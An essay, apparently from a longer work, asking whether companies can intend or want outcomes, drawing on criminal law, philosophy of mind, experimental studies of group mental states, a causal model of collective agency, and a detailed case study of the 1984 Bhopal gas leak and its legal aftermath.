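Diamantis's approach works less well for the toy company. If one man tested some paint, found it was poisonous and then used it on teething rings, jurors would be horrified. But the toy company did these things through two people who had never met, and describing its conduct as one person's leaves out the fact that explains what happened. Diamantis could let the jurors hear how the company had divided the work, but they might then infer that it was careless, not that it knew the paint was poisonous.

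Software creates a further difficulty for any approach that borrows an employee's intent, because when a program makes a decision, there may be no employee who had the relevant intent. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat companies as knowing what is stored on their servers and intending what their automated systems decide. He adapts a philosophical theory on which a notebook can be part of a person's mind if she relies on it to remember things. Bant discusses AMP, an Australian financial group whose software charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice between 2015 and 2019. Australian bank directors had blamed similar charges on administrative errors, but Bant replies that AMP's software apparently did what its designers had set it up to do, which was to keep charging until someone intervened. This shows that AMP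 meant to keep taking regular payments, but it is weaker evidence that AMP meant to take them from the dead. Bant also relies on AMP's failure to check the results for so long. In her view, the software isn't an agent, so responsibility rests with the company that uses it.

### Whether these tests only find bad organisation

An obvious objection is that such tests count bad organisation as intent. A company that trains its staff poorly, ignores complaints and keeps its departments apart has behaved badly, but that doesn't show it intended the harm that resulted.

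The objection has no force against the 2007 Act, under which juries convict organisations of gross carelessness, not intent. It is much stronger against Australia's culture provisions, because a culture can lead to a crime that nobody intended. The trial judge in the Bank of New England case also stretched the idea of intent by letting flagrant indifference count as wilfulness.

Bant's theory does better, because she asks what a system is for and allows for mistakes. But her test is too broad if a court can find that a company intended whatever its system usually produces. Chemotherapy usually makes patients' hair fall out, and a hospital that provides it knows this without intending it. Bant also expects the company to prove that it made a mistake. This may be reasonable in a civil case, since the company knows most about its own systems. In a criminal trial, it would partly reverse the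 usual rule that prosecutors must prove intent.

We can often tell intended results from side effects by asking what the company would do if the harm stopped. If a new drug spared patients' hair, the hospital would have no reason to change anything. If the phone insurer's customers all remembered to cancel, its income would fall, and it might well look for another way to keep them. Captain Cook College faced this situation when its safeguards were getting unsuitable students to leave, and it removed them. Removing the safeguards is better evidence of intent than the number of students harmed. By the same test, the delivery firm didn't intend to hit a cyclist, however many accidents its schedules caused, since it would have earned just as much without them.

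Bant could also point out that courts already stretch the idea of intent for human defendants, as the English rule on virtually certain deaths shows, so a company can't complain merely because the law does the same to it. It has a better complaint if the law requires less proof against companies than against people. Nyquist and colleagues worry that collective intent could make a company guilty on evidence that would not convict any person.

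Legislators could avoid the dispute by creating more offences that don't require corporate intent. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, for example, a company is guilty if someone who works for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The company's fault is its failure to prevent the crime. Bant accepts that such offences are useful, but argues that they can understate what a company has done. If it built a scheme to take money from confused customers, convicting it of failing to prevent a crime makes the scheme sound like an oversight. Such offences also usually require an individual to have committed the underlying crime, and perhaps nobody at the phone insurer did.

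## What counts as wanting, and whether companies meet the test

Perhaps nobody at the phone insurer meant to profit from forgetful customers, but the company behaved much like a person who did. Whether the company itself intended this depends on what an intention is. One view is that an intention is any state that plays the right part in guiding behaviour, whatever kind of thing has it. The other view also requires that the thing be conscious or able to feel.

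*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a leading defender of each of two answers to what counts as wanting. Christian List requires only goals and representations that a system can act on, which the small robot in his example has. Manuel Velasquez requires a conscious mind, so he thinks companies have only as-if intentions. Both tests give the same result for nearly all people and for simple objects such as teapots, but they can give different results for a company.

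### Intentions and consciousness

Suppose Ruth has decided to cut back her hedge on Saturday. She still intends to do so while she is in a dreamless sleep on Thursday night, presumably because she is disposed to act on the decision when she wakes, by collecting the saw and turning down other plans. If an intention is a disposition to behave in certain ways, a company can have one too. According to Fourie, List, like Deborah Tollefsen, appeals to social science, which he thinks could not make sense of firms and states without ascribing goals to them.

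Velasquez's side can reply that Ruth will wake up. John Searle argued that an unconscious state is a mental state only if it could become conscious. Ruth's plan meets this condition, because she will become aware of it if someone asks her about Saturday. If someone asks a manager at the other insurer about the paper receipts rule, he may become aware of the rule, but the awareness will be his, not the company's. So the example of sleep shows that an intention can exist while nobody is conscious of it, but not that something that is never conscious can have one.

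Another argument concerns meaning. The word "eggs" on a shopping list refers to eggs only because people can read it. A company's budgets and minutes likewise refer to the Leeds warehouse only because employees understand them, whereas Ruth's plan is about her hedge without anyone having to read it. Someone on List's side could answer that Ruth's plan is about the hedge because she formed it by looking at the hedge and it will lead her to cut it. The company's plan is connected to the warehouse in a similar way, through surveyors and removal vans. But the company's connections depend on people who understand the plan, and it is hard to say whether that matters.

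Feeling seems more important for wanting than for intending. Intending to do something depends largely on what one goes on to do. But to want an outcome is to favour it, and it is puzzling how anything could favour an outcome if nothing could please or disappoint it. People do want some things without any feeling, such as a new passport, but they usually want the passport for a holiday they expect to enjoy. A company that can't enjoy anything would have to want everything without feeling, as people want passports.

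### Whether a company could be conscious or afraid

Most people who think that wanting requires consciousness conclude that companies want nothing. In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who think that minds are entirely physical, should be slower to draw that conclusion. He imagines two kinds of alien. One has a brain spread across detachable limbs, which exchange signals by light. The other has a head full of insects that do what neurons do in ours. If these aliens talked and behaved as intelligently as we do, a materialist would have little reason to deny that they were conscious. So it seems that a conscious being can be scattered in space and have smaller animals as its parts.

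The United States is also scattered and made up of animals, its people. They exchange a great deal of information, and through them the country guards its borders, tracks its finances and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist who accepts the aliens needs a principled reason to exclude the country. One could reject materialism because the conclusion is absurd, or look for a principle that admits only the aliens. But absurdity may be a weak objection in this field. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel calls the hope of finding a thoroughly commonsensical theory "wishful thinking against the evidence".

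Schwitzgebel's argument that materialists can't simply assume companies lack consciousness works better for a multinational with 300,000 employees than for a bakery chain with three directors. Even if he is right about the multinational, we would still need evidence that it wants a particular thing, because a being can be conscious without having a particular desire. A newborn baby, for example, is conscious but has no wishes about warehouses.

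In *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (2016), the legal theorist Sylvia Rich argues that companies have emotions, which they draw from the emotions of various members. She is responding to critics, who often say that companies can't be moral agents because they have no emotions. She thinks a company's emotional range is narrower than a person's, because a company exists for a purpose. She also questions how closely morality depends on emotion, so her case for moral agency doesn't rest entirely on companies having emotions. On her view, a company could, in very limited circumstances, plead duress, an excuse that depends on having acted out of fear.

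Suppose a gang threatens to burn down a haulage firm's depot unless the firm carries drugs. The drivers fear for their lives and the finance director fears bankruptcy, so the firm drops its other plans and complies. It is natural to say that the firm acted out of fear, and the fear affected the firm much as fear affects a person. But only the drivers and the finance director seem to have felt anything. Someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling will ask who feels the firm's own fear, and pointing to the drivers doesn't answer that. Rich's approach is also least helpful where the members have no relevant feelings to draw on, as with the staff who apply the receipts rule and just think it is silly.

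### How natural it sounds

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) tested whether ordinary speakers think a company can have some mental states but not others. They asked people to rate sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). According to Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, "Acme Corp. intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.6 and "Acme Corp. wants to change its corporate image" 6.3. Five sentences about experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people ascribe mental states to companies, but not states that require consciousness.

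They also compared sentences with and without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" sounded natural, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" sounded weird. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence specifies what the regret is about. They moved that detail to the sentences with "feeling" and tested them on 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh.

| Average rating out of 7 | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
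|---|---|---|
| Regrets | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Is feeling regret | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Is upset | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Is feeling upset | 1.9 | 3.9 |

The sentences with "feeling" now scored higher, although neither difference was statistically significant. One of the new sentences was "Acme Corporation regrets", which would sound odd with any subject. In a fairer comparison, 48 students read about a stockbroker who describes depression as cutting back on activity to reflect on mistakes. They rated his remark that Acme "is depressed" at 4.1 and his remark that it "is feeling depressed" at 4.0.

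In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico (2010) varied the language of feeling and the amount of detail separately, for both individuals and groups. About sixty people rated sentences such as "McDonalds is feeling upset" and "Donald is feeling upset", with or without "about the court's recent ruling". The language of feeling made no significant difference. The added detail made a large difference to the ratings for groups but almost none for individuals.

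The evidence that people refuse to ascribe feelings to companies is shaky. Even if they do refuse, Sytsma and Machery point out that the reason may be that a company can't do what joyful people do, such as smile or laugh. Their students also gave a rating of only 1.2 to "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce", which has nothing to do with consciousness. The high ratings for "intends" and "wants" are more secure, because the same two sentences averaged 6.5 and 6.1 when Sytsma and Machery repeated that part of the experiment.

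### Whether people mean the company or its members

A sentence about a group can sound natural because listeners take it as shorthand for a claim about its members. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, re-examined the experiments on groups and tested whether people take such sentences this way. People certainly do sometimes. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, cite research in which people tended to agree that "The Sigma Chi fraternity got drunk" if each member had got drunk in his role as a member, though nobody thinks the fraternity has a body of its own.

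Jenkins and colleagues then tested whether people would say that a group wants something that none of its members wants. They recruited 116 students and faculty outside a dining hall at Yale and gave each of them eight short stories. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and can't stand classical music, while others want classical and dislike punk, so the association chooses classic rock. The conditions were split equally among three questions: whether the association preferred classic rock to every other type of music, whether any member did, and whether each member did. People answered on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes).

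In four of the stories, a group could have a mental state that no member had. People asked about the group in these stories agreed significantly more than people asked either question about members, and their average was clearly above the midpoint of the scale. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology says that participants "overwhelmingly" thought the committee in the music story wanted the third kind of music and that no member did. The other four stories tested whether members could have a state that their group lacked. In one, opponents of the death penalty form a historical society with the same members, and people were less willing to say that the society wants to fight the death penalty than that its members do.

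This is good evidence against the view that people always use such sentences as shorthand for what the members want. But each participant answered only one type of question, so the conclusion comes from comparing different people's answers to the same stories. No single person said both that the group wanted something and that no member did. The music story is also a rather mild case. Classic rock was nobody's favourite, but both sides may have wanted it as a compromise once they knew they couldn't have their first choice. Another story, in which an organisation knows how to build a space shuttle although no member does, is about knowledge rather than wanting.

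Knobe found that if a chairman approves a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally, even if he didn't care about the environment either way. If the programme will help the environment, most say he didn't help it intentionally. *The Group Knobe Effect* describes later experiments that found the same asymmetry for groups, even when the wording made clear that the intention belonged to the group as a whole. These results are further evidence that people ascribe intentions to groups themselves. But they also suggest that people call a result intentional partly because it is bad, which is a reason to be careful about using public opinion as a guide to what a company intended.

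In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 19 people's brains while they read sentences such as "United Food Corp. was sure that rutabaga production was going down." Other sentences said the same about a man called George Hailwood, or gave only statistics. Three brain regions that people use to think about other minds were more active for the company and the man than for the statistics, with no significant difference between the company and the man. The pattern was similar when participants predicted whether the man or the company would recall contaminated asparagus or cover it up, even though the questions never mentioned beliefs or wishes.

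With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have been imagining United Food's managers. In another imaging study, *Common brain regions with distinct patterns of neural responses during mentalizing*, Contreras, Schirmer and colleagues report that thinking about groups and individuals involves the same regions but different patterns of response. Such scans are evidence about the people doing the thinking, not about the groups they think about. Contreras and colleagues state flatly at the start of their summary that a group does not have a mind, so they saw no conflict between that and their results.

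Ordinary speech is still relevant, because "want" and "intend" are ordinary words. If competent speakers readily say that a company wants what no member wants, anyone who calls such sentences false needs to explain the speakers' mistake. We also can't assume that ordinary speakers tie every mental state to feeling. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* lists, as one of the claims made in the field, that people widely accept that there can be pains nobody feels. But speakers can agree about what a word means and still be wrong about what it applies to. People called whales fish for centuries, and a survey of their usage would not have revealed the error.

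### Whether companies are consistent enough to have goals

If List's answer is right, we still have to look at what companies do. One objection, made in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, is that they are too disorganised to have goals of their own. The article asks whether companies are a good model for AI systems far more intelligent than people. It points out that people in a company don't all work towards the same goals, and that an executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution. Companies sometimes act as if they wish to survive, and sometimes as if their executives are lazy. A company might gain if somebody murdered a rival's chief executive, but the employee who took the risk would get little of the benefit.

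Arbital concludes that companies seldom act in a unified way for an interest that goes against the non-financial personal interests of everyone in them, including executives, employees and shareholders. This seems right, and it limits how far a company's goals can depart from what its people will put up with. But it doesn't rule out a goal that nobody in the company favours. The staff at the insurer don't want the receipts rule, but they apply it because it takes little effort and they want to keep their jobs.

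According to certain mathematical theorems, a sufficiently consistent agent behaves as if it were maximising a single measure of value. The article also says that neither companies nor people meet the theorems' conditions. A man who buys a gym membership in January and never goes is inconsistent, but he may still want to be fit. So a company doesn't need perfect consistency to have goals, although it does need some. If one department spends a year reducing packaging while another orders heavier boxes, it is hard to say that the company wants less packaging.

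Some companies have pursued the same aim for far longer than most executives stay in their jobs. In 2006, an American judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public about smoking for about fifty years. This is strong evidence of a stable goal, but many executives benefited from selling cigarettes, so it isn't a case in which nobody wanted what the companies were doing.

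Steady profits are weaker evidence that a company wants profit than they seem, because companies that lose money for long enough usually close. Those that remain would seem to be aiming at profit even if some had reached it by chance. Finding a way round an obstacle to a goal is stronger evidence that a company has that goal. By that test, a company may well have some goals but lack others that its annual report mentions.

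### A causal definition of a group agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this kind of test precise. It treats a group as an agent if we can predict the group's behaviour by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. The paper is mainly about the risk that several AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has, but the definition applies to any group.

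They begin with a detailed causal model in which each member makes its own decisions. They then look for a simpler model in which one decision-maker stands in for the group and always chooses what best serves some goal. The simple model has to give the right answer when circumstances change, as well as when they stay the same. Suppose *y* is a change to the detailed model, ω(*y*) is the corresponding change to the simple one, and τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones. The requirement is that

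τ(outcome of the detailed model after *y*) = outcome of the simple model after ω(*y*)

for every change that the translation covers. Where chance is involved, the two sides must have the same probabilities.

The simplest example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts its reward. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one, so neither aims for a high reward. But if the critic predicts accurately for every action, the action with the highest prediction also has the highest expected reward. The two parts together therefore behave like one agent trying to get as much reward as possible, and the researchers prove that modeling them as a single agent is valid.

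A company could work in the same way. Suppose Vera's bonus depends only on how accurately she forecasts the profits of possible new shops, and Will's depends only on Vera's forecast for the site he picks. Neither needs to care about the actual profits. When a new bypass makes a site in Hull more attractive, Vera raises her forecast and Will chooses Hull. Anyone who assumes the pair wants profit will predict this correctly. Whoever designed the bonuses presumably wanted the company to make a profit, but the bonuses could stay in place after that person leaves.

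The definition needs a safeguard, because without one a stone would count as perfectly pursuing the goal of a thing that is indifferent to every outcome, whatever the stone did. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish agents whose behaviour changes in response to some change in their circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent of this kind if none of its members ever adapts to circumstances. If the insurer's staff and software kept refusing claims whatever happened, the insurer would fail the test, as the jammed vending machine does.

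Groups can also meet the definition to different degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When each country followed its median voter, the error was 89 percent smaller than if they had assumed that pollution would stay the same. With a more elaborate voting system, it was 95 percent smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9 percent larger.

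The results come from invented voters, but they suggest that whether a group has goals depends a lot on how it makes decisions. A company with settled procedures may be easy to predict as a single agent, while one that follows whichever manager spoke last may not be. The definition is also undemanding, since a thermostat would probably meet it. Jørgensen and colleagues say they don't consider rational, goal-driven behaviour the whole of agency.

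### What evidence could settle

Researchers could apply a test like this to a real company by recording what it does when a chief executive leaves, when a regulator bans its usual methods, or when more of its customers remember to cancel. If a model that gives the company one steady goal predicts its behavior well, and its employees want other things, then the company has a goal in List's sense that none of them shares. If the model stops predicting well whenever particular managers leave, the goal probably belonged to those managers.

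Kirk Ludwig could accept the results of such a study and still say that only people have intentions. Under the causal definition, the simple model is a summary of the detailed one, so its success doesn't show that the detailed one left anything out. List would agree that the company's behaviour depends on its people and the rules they accept, but would say that together they amount to a company with a goal.

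Consciousness is harder to investigate, because scientists don't agree on a test for it even in animals. But suppose a reliable test showed that the insurer's staff are conscious and the company is not. Velasquez would conclude that the insurer wants nothing, while List could conclude that a thing can want something without being conscious. Another experiment wouldn't help them, because they would already agree on the test results. They would have to argue about what we need the idea of wanting for, and whether it can serve that purpose when applied to something that feels nothing.

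## Bhopal and responsibility for harm that nobody wanted

People need the idea of wanting partly to decide whom to blame. A driver who runs over his neighbour's dog because he hates it deserves more blame than one who was reading a text message, but the second driver still deserves some, even though he didn't want to hurt the dog. If companies are like drivers in this respect, we can hold a company responsible without first settling whether it can want anything. The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 is a severe test of this idea, because it killed thousands of people and there is no good evidence that anyone wanted it to.

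### The plant and the leak

The leak came from a pesticide plant owned by Union Carbide India. Eckerman and Børsen (2018), in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, explain that an American company, Union Carbide Corporation, held 50.9 percent of Union Carbide India's shares. Indian investors, including the Indian government and banks it controlled, held the rest. The American company also provided the plant's basic design and set its operating procedures, according to Murphy-Medley (2001), in *Exportation of Risk*.

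From 1980, the plant produced methyl isocyanate (MIC), a poisonous liquid used to make the pesticide Sevin. Union Carbide had earlier made Sevin without MIC, but changed to a more dangerous process to save money. MIC reacts with water and gives off heat and carbon dioxide. In a closed tank, the heat speeds up the reaction, and the pressure can rise until the gas escapes. Union Carbide's manuals described this danger in the 1970s. According to JPT (2014), a magazine for petroleum engineers, the design called for storing as little MIC as possible and keeping it cold.

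The MIC unit was too large from the start and always ran at a loss. In May 1982, a safety team from Union Carbide found 61 hazards, 30 of them major, but reported that none needed immediate correction. The plant's trade union gave out 6,000 posters about the dangers, and one of its leaders went on hunger strike at the gate. The managers sacked union leaders who complained.

They also went on cutting costs. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, describes a programme in 1983 that made deep cuts in staff, maintenance and training. In June 1984, the managers turned off the refrigeration to save money and sent the coolant to other plants. By December, the plant had stopped making MIC but still had about 40 tonnes of it in one tank, E610. Most of the safeguards were missing:

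- The tank was over 80 percent full, although the design limit was 50 percent.
- The refrigeration was off, so the MIC was warmer and would react faster.
- The scrubber, a tower of caustic soda for neutralising escaping gas, was not running.
- The flare, which should have burned off any remaining gas, was out of action because workers had removed a pipe for maintenance.
- The emergency water spray could not reach the top of the vent.

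On the evening of 2 December, a supervisor who had come from another unit told untrained workers to flush out a set of pipes with water. At some point water got into tank E610. Estimates of the amount range from 500 litres, in the French government's accident database ARIA (2014), to about a tonne, in Macleod's account. Towards midnight, workers noticed MIC in the air, but leaks were common and their colleagues saw no need to act. Then the tank began to rumble. The gas escaped through the vent and drifted over the old part of the city, where most people were asleep. The alarm meant to warn them did not sound until about two in the morning. Many people ran downwind. Macleod thinks that a wet cloth over the mouth and nose might have saved many lives if people had also known to stay indoors or run across the wind.

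Nobody knows how many people died. A year after the disaster, the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* gave a figure of more than 2,000. The official figure was 3,928 in 1991, and Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* cites official records of 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) gives at least 5,479 deaths. Eckerman and Børsen think at least 8,000 people probably died in the first days. They report that the police dumped some bodies in the Narmada River without registering them, which would make the official count too low. Legally India's *Bhopal Verdict- Not so bad* gives 20,000 deaths, presumably including people who died of their injuries years later.

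### How the water got in

According to the official Indian scientific investigation, the water came from the pipe washing. Before washing pipes like these, workers should insert a metal disc to block the way to the tanks. Nobody did, so by this account the water ran through about 150 metres of pipe into tank E610. Former workers and campaigners add that a jumper line, an extra connecting pipe, made this possible.

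Critics object that the water pressure was too low, that closed valves would have blocked the water, and that investigators who drilled into the pipe two months later found no water at its lowest point. Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves the workers opened that night. She adds that the violent reaction could have cleared the pipe, or that the water could have leaked out through the pipe's joints.

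Union Carbide blamed sabotage. In December 1985, its chairman, Warren Anderson, told employees that "all the evidence points to a deliberate act", the Los Angeles Times reported. A later company statement says the consultancy Arthur D. Little reached the same conclusion after a thorough investigation. *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (Kalelkar, 1988) presented the disaster as a case study to a conference of chemical engineers. On this account, a disgruntled worker connected a hose directly to the tank. The evidence includes a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and signs that staff had altered the log sheets.

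This evidence is circumstantial. Staff might alter a log to hide either a mistake or a crime, and everyone on the shift disputed the sabotage theory. Campaigners argue that a saboteur would have died at once. Union Carbide, whose main defence was sabotage, also paid for the report. These objections don't disprove the theory, but there are other possible explanations, such as a worker mistaking a water hose for a nitrogen hose, or contamination building up over several weeks. Macleod concludes that it is now too late to be sure.

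The dispute over how the water got in matters less for Union Carbide's responsibility than the company hoped. Macleod argues that, whatever the cause, the disaster would not have happened, or would have been much less severe, if the safety systems had been working as designed. Union Carbide admitted in its own investigation that most of them were not. A saboteur would deserve a great deal of blame, but a company that stores 40 tonnes of poison beside a crowded city is supposed to plan for both mistakes and sabotage by angry employees.

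### What people at Union Carbide wanted

Some people at Union Carbide wanted lower costs, and they got them by turning off the refrigeration and employing fewer maintenance workers. They also wanted to keep making Sevin from the MIC in the tanks. As far as anyone knows, nobody who made these decisions wanted the gas to escape. The leak wasn't a means to anything they wanted either, since they would have saved just as much money without it. By contrast, Captain Cook College could profit from unsuitable students only by keeping them enrolled.

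If the sabotage theory is true, one person did want water in the tank, though he may only have wanted to spoil the MIC. Even under the American rule, his intent would not count as the company's, because he would have been acting against his employer rather than to benefit it.

Bhopal is not an example of a company intending what no employee intended, because Union Carbide's managers shared the aims we can most plausibly ascribe to the company. Peter French could reply that Union Carbide had a settled policy of accepting lower safety standards in India, which grew out of many separate decisions and was never chosen as a whole by anyone. Eckerman and Børsen do find a double standard. Union Carbide inspected its American and European plants every year and its other plants every two years, and a plant in West Virginia had a computerised alarm system while Bhopal relied on people watching dials.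 But a policy of spending less on safety is not an intention to release the gas.

It is harder to say what people foresaw. The manuals warned about water, and the 1982 inspectors warned about the equipment. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, managers at Union Carbide also received a report in September 1984 on the West Virginia plant, whose blueprints the company had used for Bhopal. The report described how leaking water could start a runaway reaction in that plant's MIC tanks. Anyone who understood all this and still let the Bhopal plant carry on was reckless. But the report was about another plant, and the 1982 inspectors had found no imminent danger. Macleod thinks that the local managers underestimated the risk from stored MIC once production had stopped. If so, they were probably negligent, because they should have seen the danger.

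### What state of mind the law required

The victims' claims for compensation never reached a full trial. In March 1985, India passed a law that let the government represent all of them, and in 1989 it settled with Union Carbide for $470 million. SCC Online says the company deposited the money with the Supreme Court that year. A settlement requires no finding about anyone's state of mind, or even about fault, and Union Carbide admitted no liability. Macleod calculates that a family received about 100,000 rupees for a death, or roughly five years' wages.

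By then, the Supreme Court of India had announced a rule under which the company's state of mind would not have mattered. On 4 December 1985, a year after Bhopal, oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi. The court was already hearing a case about the factory, *M. C. Mehta v. Union of India*. In December 1986, Chief Justice P. N. Bhagwati held that a business in a hazardous industry owes the community an absolute duty to ensure that nobody is harmed. If somebody is, the business must pay, even if it took all reasonable care.

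An older English rule, from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), also makes people pay when something dangerous escapes from their land, even if they were careful. That rule has exceptions, such as natural disasters and the acts of strangers, but Bhagwati allowed none. He reasoned that only the business has the resources to discover the dangers and guard against them, and that paying for accidents is part of the cost of profiting from dangerous work. He also said that larger and more prosperous businesses should pay more, so that the payment would deter them.

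Under this rule, which lawyers call absolute liability, Union Carbide India would be liable even if it proved sabotage. The rule is compatible with every view about company minds. Even Manuel Velasquez, who thinks only people have intentions, could accept it as a sensible way to decide who pays. But being liable under it is little evidence of blame, since even the most careful business would have to pay. Because the case was settled, no court ever made a final award against Union Carbide on this basis.

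In the criminal case, the defendants' state of mind did matter. Prosecutors first accused them of a form of culpable homicide that required knowing their actions were likely to cause death and carried up to ten years in prison. The 1989 settlement stopped the prosecution, but the Supreme Court revived it in 1991. In 1996, the court held that the evidence could not support this charge against the Indian defendants. The evidence might show that they had run a defective plant, but not that they knew running it that night was likely to kill people. They would instead face trial under section 304A of the penal code for causing death by a rash or negligent act, which carried at most two years.

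The focus on one night helped the defendants. A man who drives for six months with failing brakes may not think on any given day that he is likely to kill someone, though he would be foolish to think he could keep driving that way safely. Still, the court was right that knowing about a danger is different from knowing that death is likely, and the charge it chose seems to fit the evidence about the local managers fairly well.

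On 7 June 2010, a magistrate in Bhopal convicted Union Carbide India and eight of its former executives, one of whom had already died. He sentenced the other seven to two years in prison, the longest term that section 304A allows. He fined each of them 100,000 rupees and the company 500,000 rupees. All seven got bail at once. The court didn't have to find that they or the company had wanted or intended any harm.

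The Indian government went back to the Supreme Court in 2010 to ask for more compensation, and lost in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). According to The Wire, the judges said that only fraud could undo a settlement and that the government had not alleged any. A dishonest state of mind could therefore have reopened the case, but only if it concerned the 1989 settlement rather than the plant. Venkatesan (2023) argues in *Supreme Court’s Curative Order Has Made Justice For Bhopal Gas Tragedy Survivors* that the order raises serious questions about how the court treated the survivors' grievances.

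Union Carbide Corporation has never stood trial. The Bhopal court declared it an absconder in 1992, and another American company, Dow, bought it in 2001. IANS's *BGIA challenges Dow Chemical's jurisdiction plea in Bhopal gas tragedy case* (2026) recounts what followed. In 2005, the court asked Dow to explain why it should not have to produce Union Carbide for trial. Dow first appeared in October 2023, after seven summonses, and said that it had come only to dispute the court's jurisdiction. (IANS also describes the case against Union Carbide India as pending, despite the 2010 conviction, perhaps because of appeals.)

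The argument was still going on in December 2026. India's Central Bureau of Investigation says jurisdiction depends on where the offence took place (Free Press Journal, *Dow Chemical Case*, 2026). A survivors' group says Dow and Union Carbide are really one business. Its lawyer complains that Dow calls Union Carbide a separate company but won't produce the documents that would settle the matter (Free Press Journal, *Dow Chemical Company Objects To CBI's Stand On Bhopal Trial*, 2026). The next hearing is on 20 January 2027.

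People's states of mind in 1984 would matter if Union Carbide came to trial, but they don't affect whether Dow must produce the company in court. The 1996 ruling concerned the Indian defendants, so Union Carbide might still face the heavier charge, which requires knowledge. Under the test from the Sanofi case, prosecutors could not combine an American manager's knowledge of the September report with an Indian manager's knowledge that the refrigeration was off.

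### Pettit's three conditions

The 2010 verdict shows that a court can hold a company responsible for a harm that nobody intended, but not that the company deserved it. In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Philip Pettit sets out three conditions that make any agent, whether a person or a group, fit to be held responsible for a choice:

- The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
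- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge which options are better.
- It has enough control to choose between the options on the basis of that judgment.

None of the conditions requires the agent to want a bad result. If the agent fails one completely, we shouldn't blame it at all, and if it fails one partly, it has a partial excuse. The driver who read a text message while driving meets all three. He could have put his phone away, he knew that he should, and nothing stopped him.

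Union Carbide met the first condition, since it could spend more or less on safety at Bhopal. It seems to have met the second, because it employed people to inspect its plants, and they reported what was wrong to the company. Velasquez would say that only the inspectors made these judgments. Pettit thinks a group can make its own judgment whenever it has a procedure for accepting or rejecting a statement, and the group can apply that procedure to "this flare is unsafe" as easily as to "this flare is expensive".

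The third condition is harder, because a company does nothing unless some person does it. If a manager turned off the refrigeration, then he, rather than the company, apparently had control. Pettit answers with the example of a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. One particular molecule breaks the glass, but the heat made it almost certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company can arrange things so that somebody will carry out its decision. If there is no money for maintenance, whoever supervises the plant will predictably end up running it with broken equipment.

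The flask shows how a company can control what happens, but the third condition also requires that the company can act on a judgment about safety. Macleod describes one that did: ICI, the British company that owned the Scottish fertiliser factory where she worked in 1984. A few months after Bhopal, staff had to listen to a recorded speech by the head of ICI, who said that if the company couldn't afford to run a process safely, it shouldn't run it at all. When the factory later lost money, ICI shut it down plant by plant but did not cut training or maintenance. Union Carbide's safer practices in West Virginia suggest that it could have acted on such a judgment too.

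Suppose, though, that a company is so badly organised that its inspectors' reports never reach anyone who can spend money. It can't act on its judgments, so it would fail the third condition and escape blame because it was badly run. Pettit thinks we may still have reason to hold such a company responsible, in the way that parents treat a teenager as responsible partly to make him so. This may work, but a parent can try to improve a teenager this way without thinking that he deserved blame for what he had already done.

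### Wrongs that individuals only partly answer for

Pettit's case for blaming companies also depends on what happens if we blame only individuals, each of whom may have a good excuse. At Bhopal, the workers with the hose had no training, and nobody had told them about the metal disc. Their supervisor was new to the unit. The local managers had orders to save money and an inspection report that mentioned no imminent danger. An executive in the United States could say that he had left daily operations to the Indian company. If we accept even half of this, the blame left for each person seems small compared with the harm. Pettit concludes that nobody is held responsible for part of the wrong unless the company is.

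He adds that leaving it unanswered would give people an incentive to profit from a dangerous business by setting up a company and dividing the work so that none of them was ever fully to blame. Confusion about who is responsible can also arise without anyone planning it, as the inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster found.

Bhopal is weaker support for this argument than it looks. The court did convict individuals, and most critics of the verdict thought that the penalties were too light and that the Americans had escaped punishment. Longer maximum sentences and better extradition might have dealt with both complaints without blaming a company. To show that blaming individuals leaves a gap, Pettit needs a case in which we know what each person did, have punished each one fairly, and still think that something is missing.

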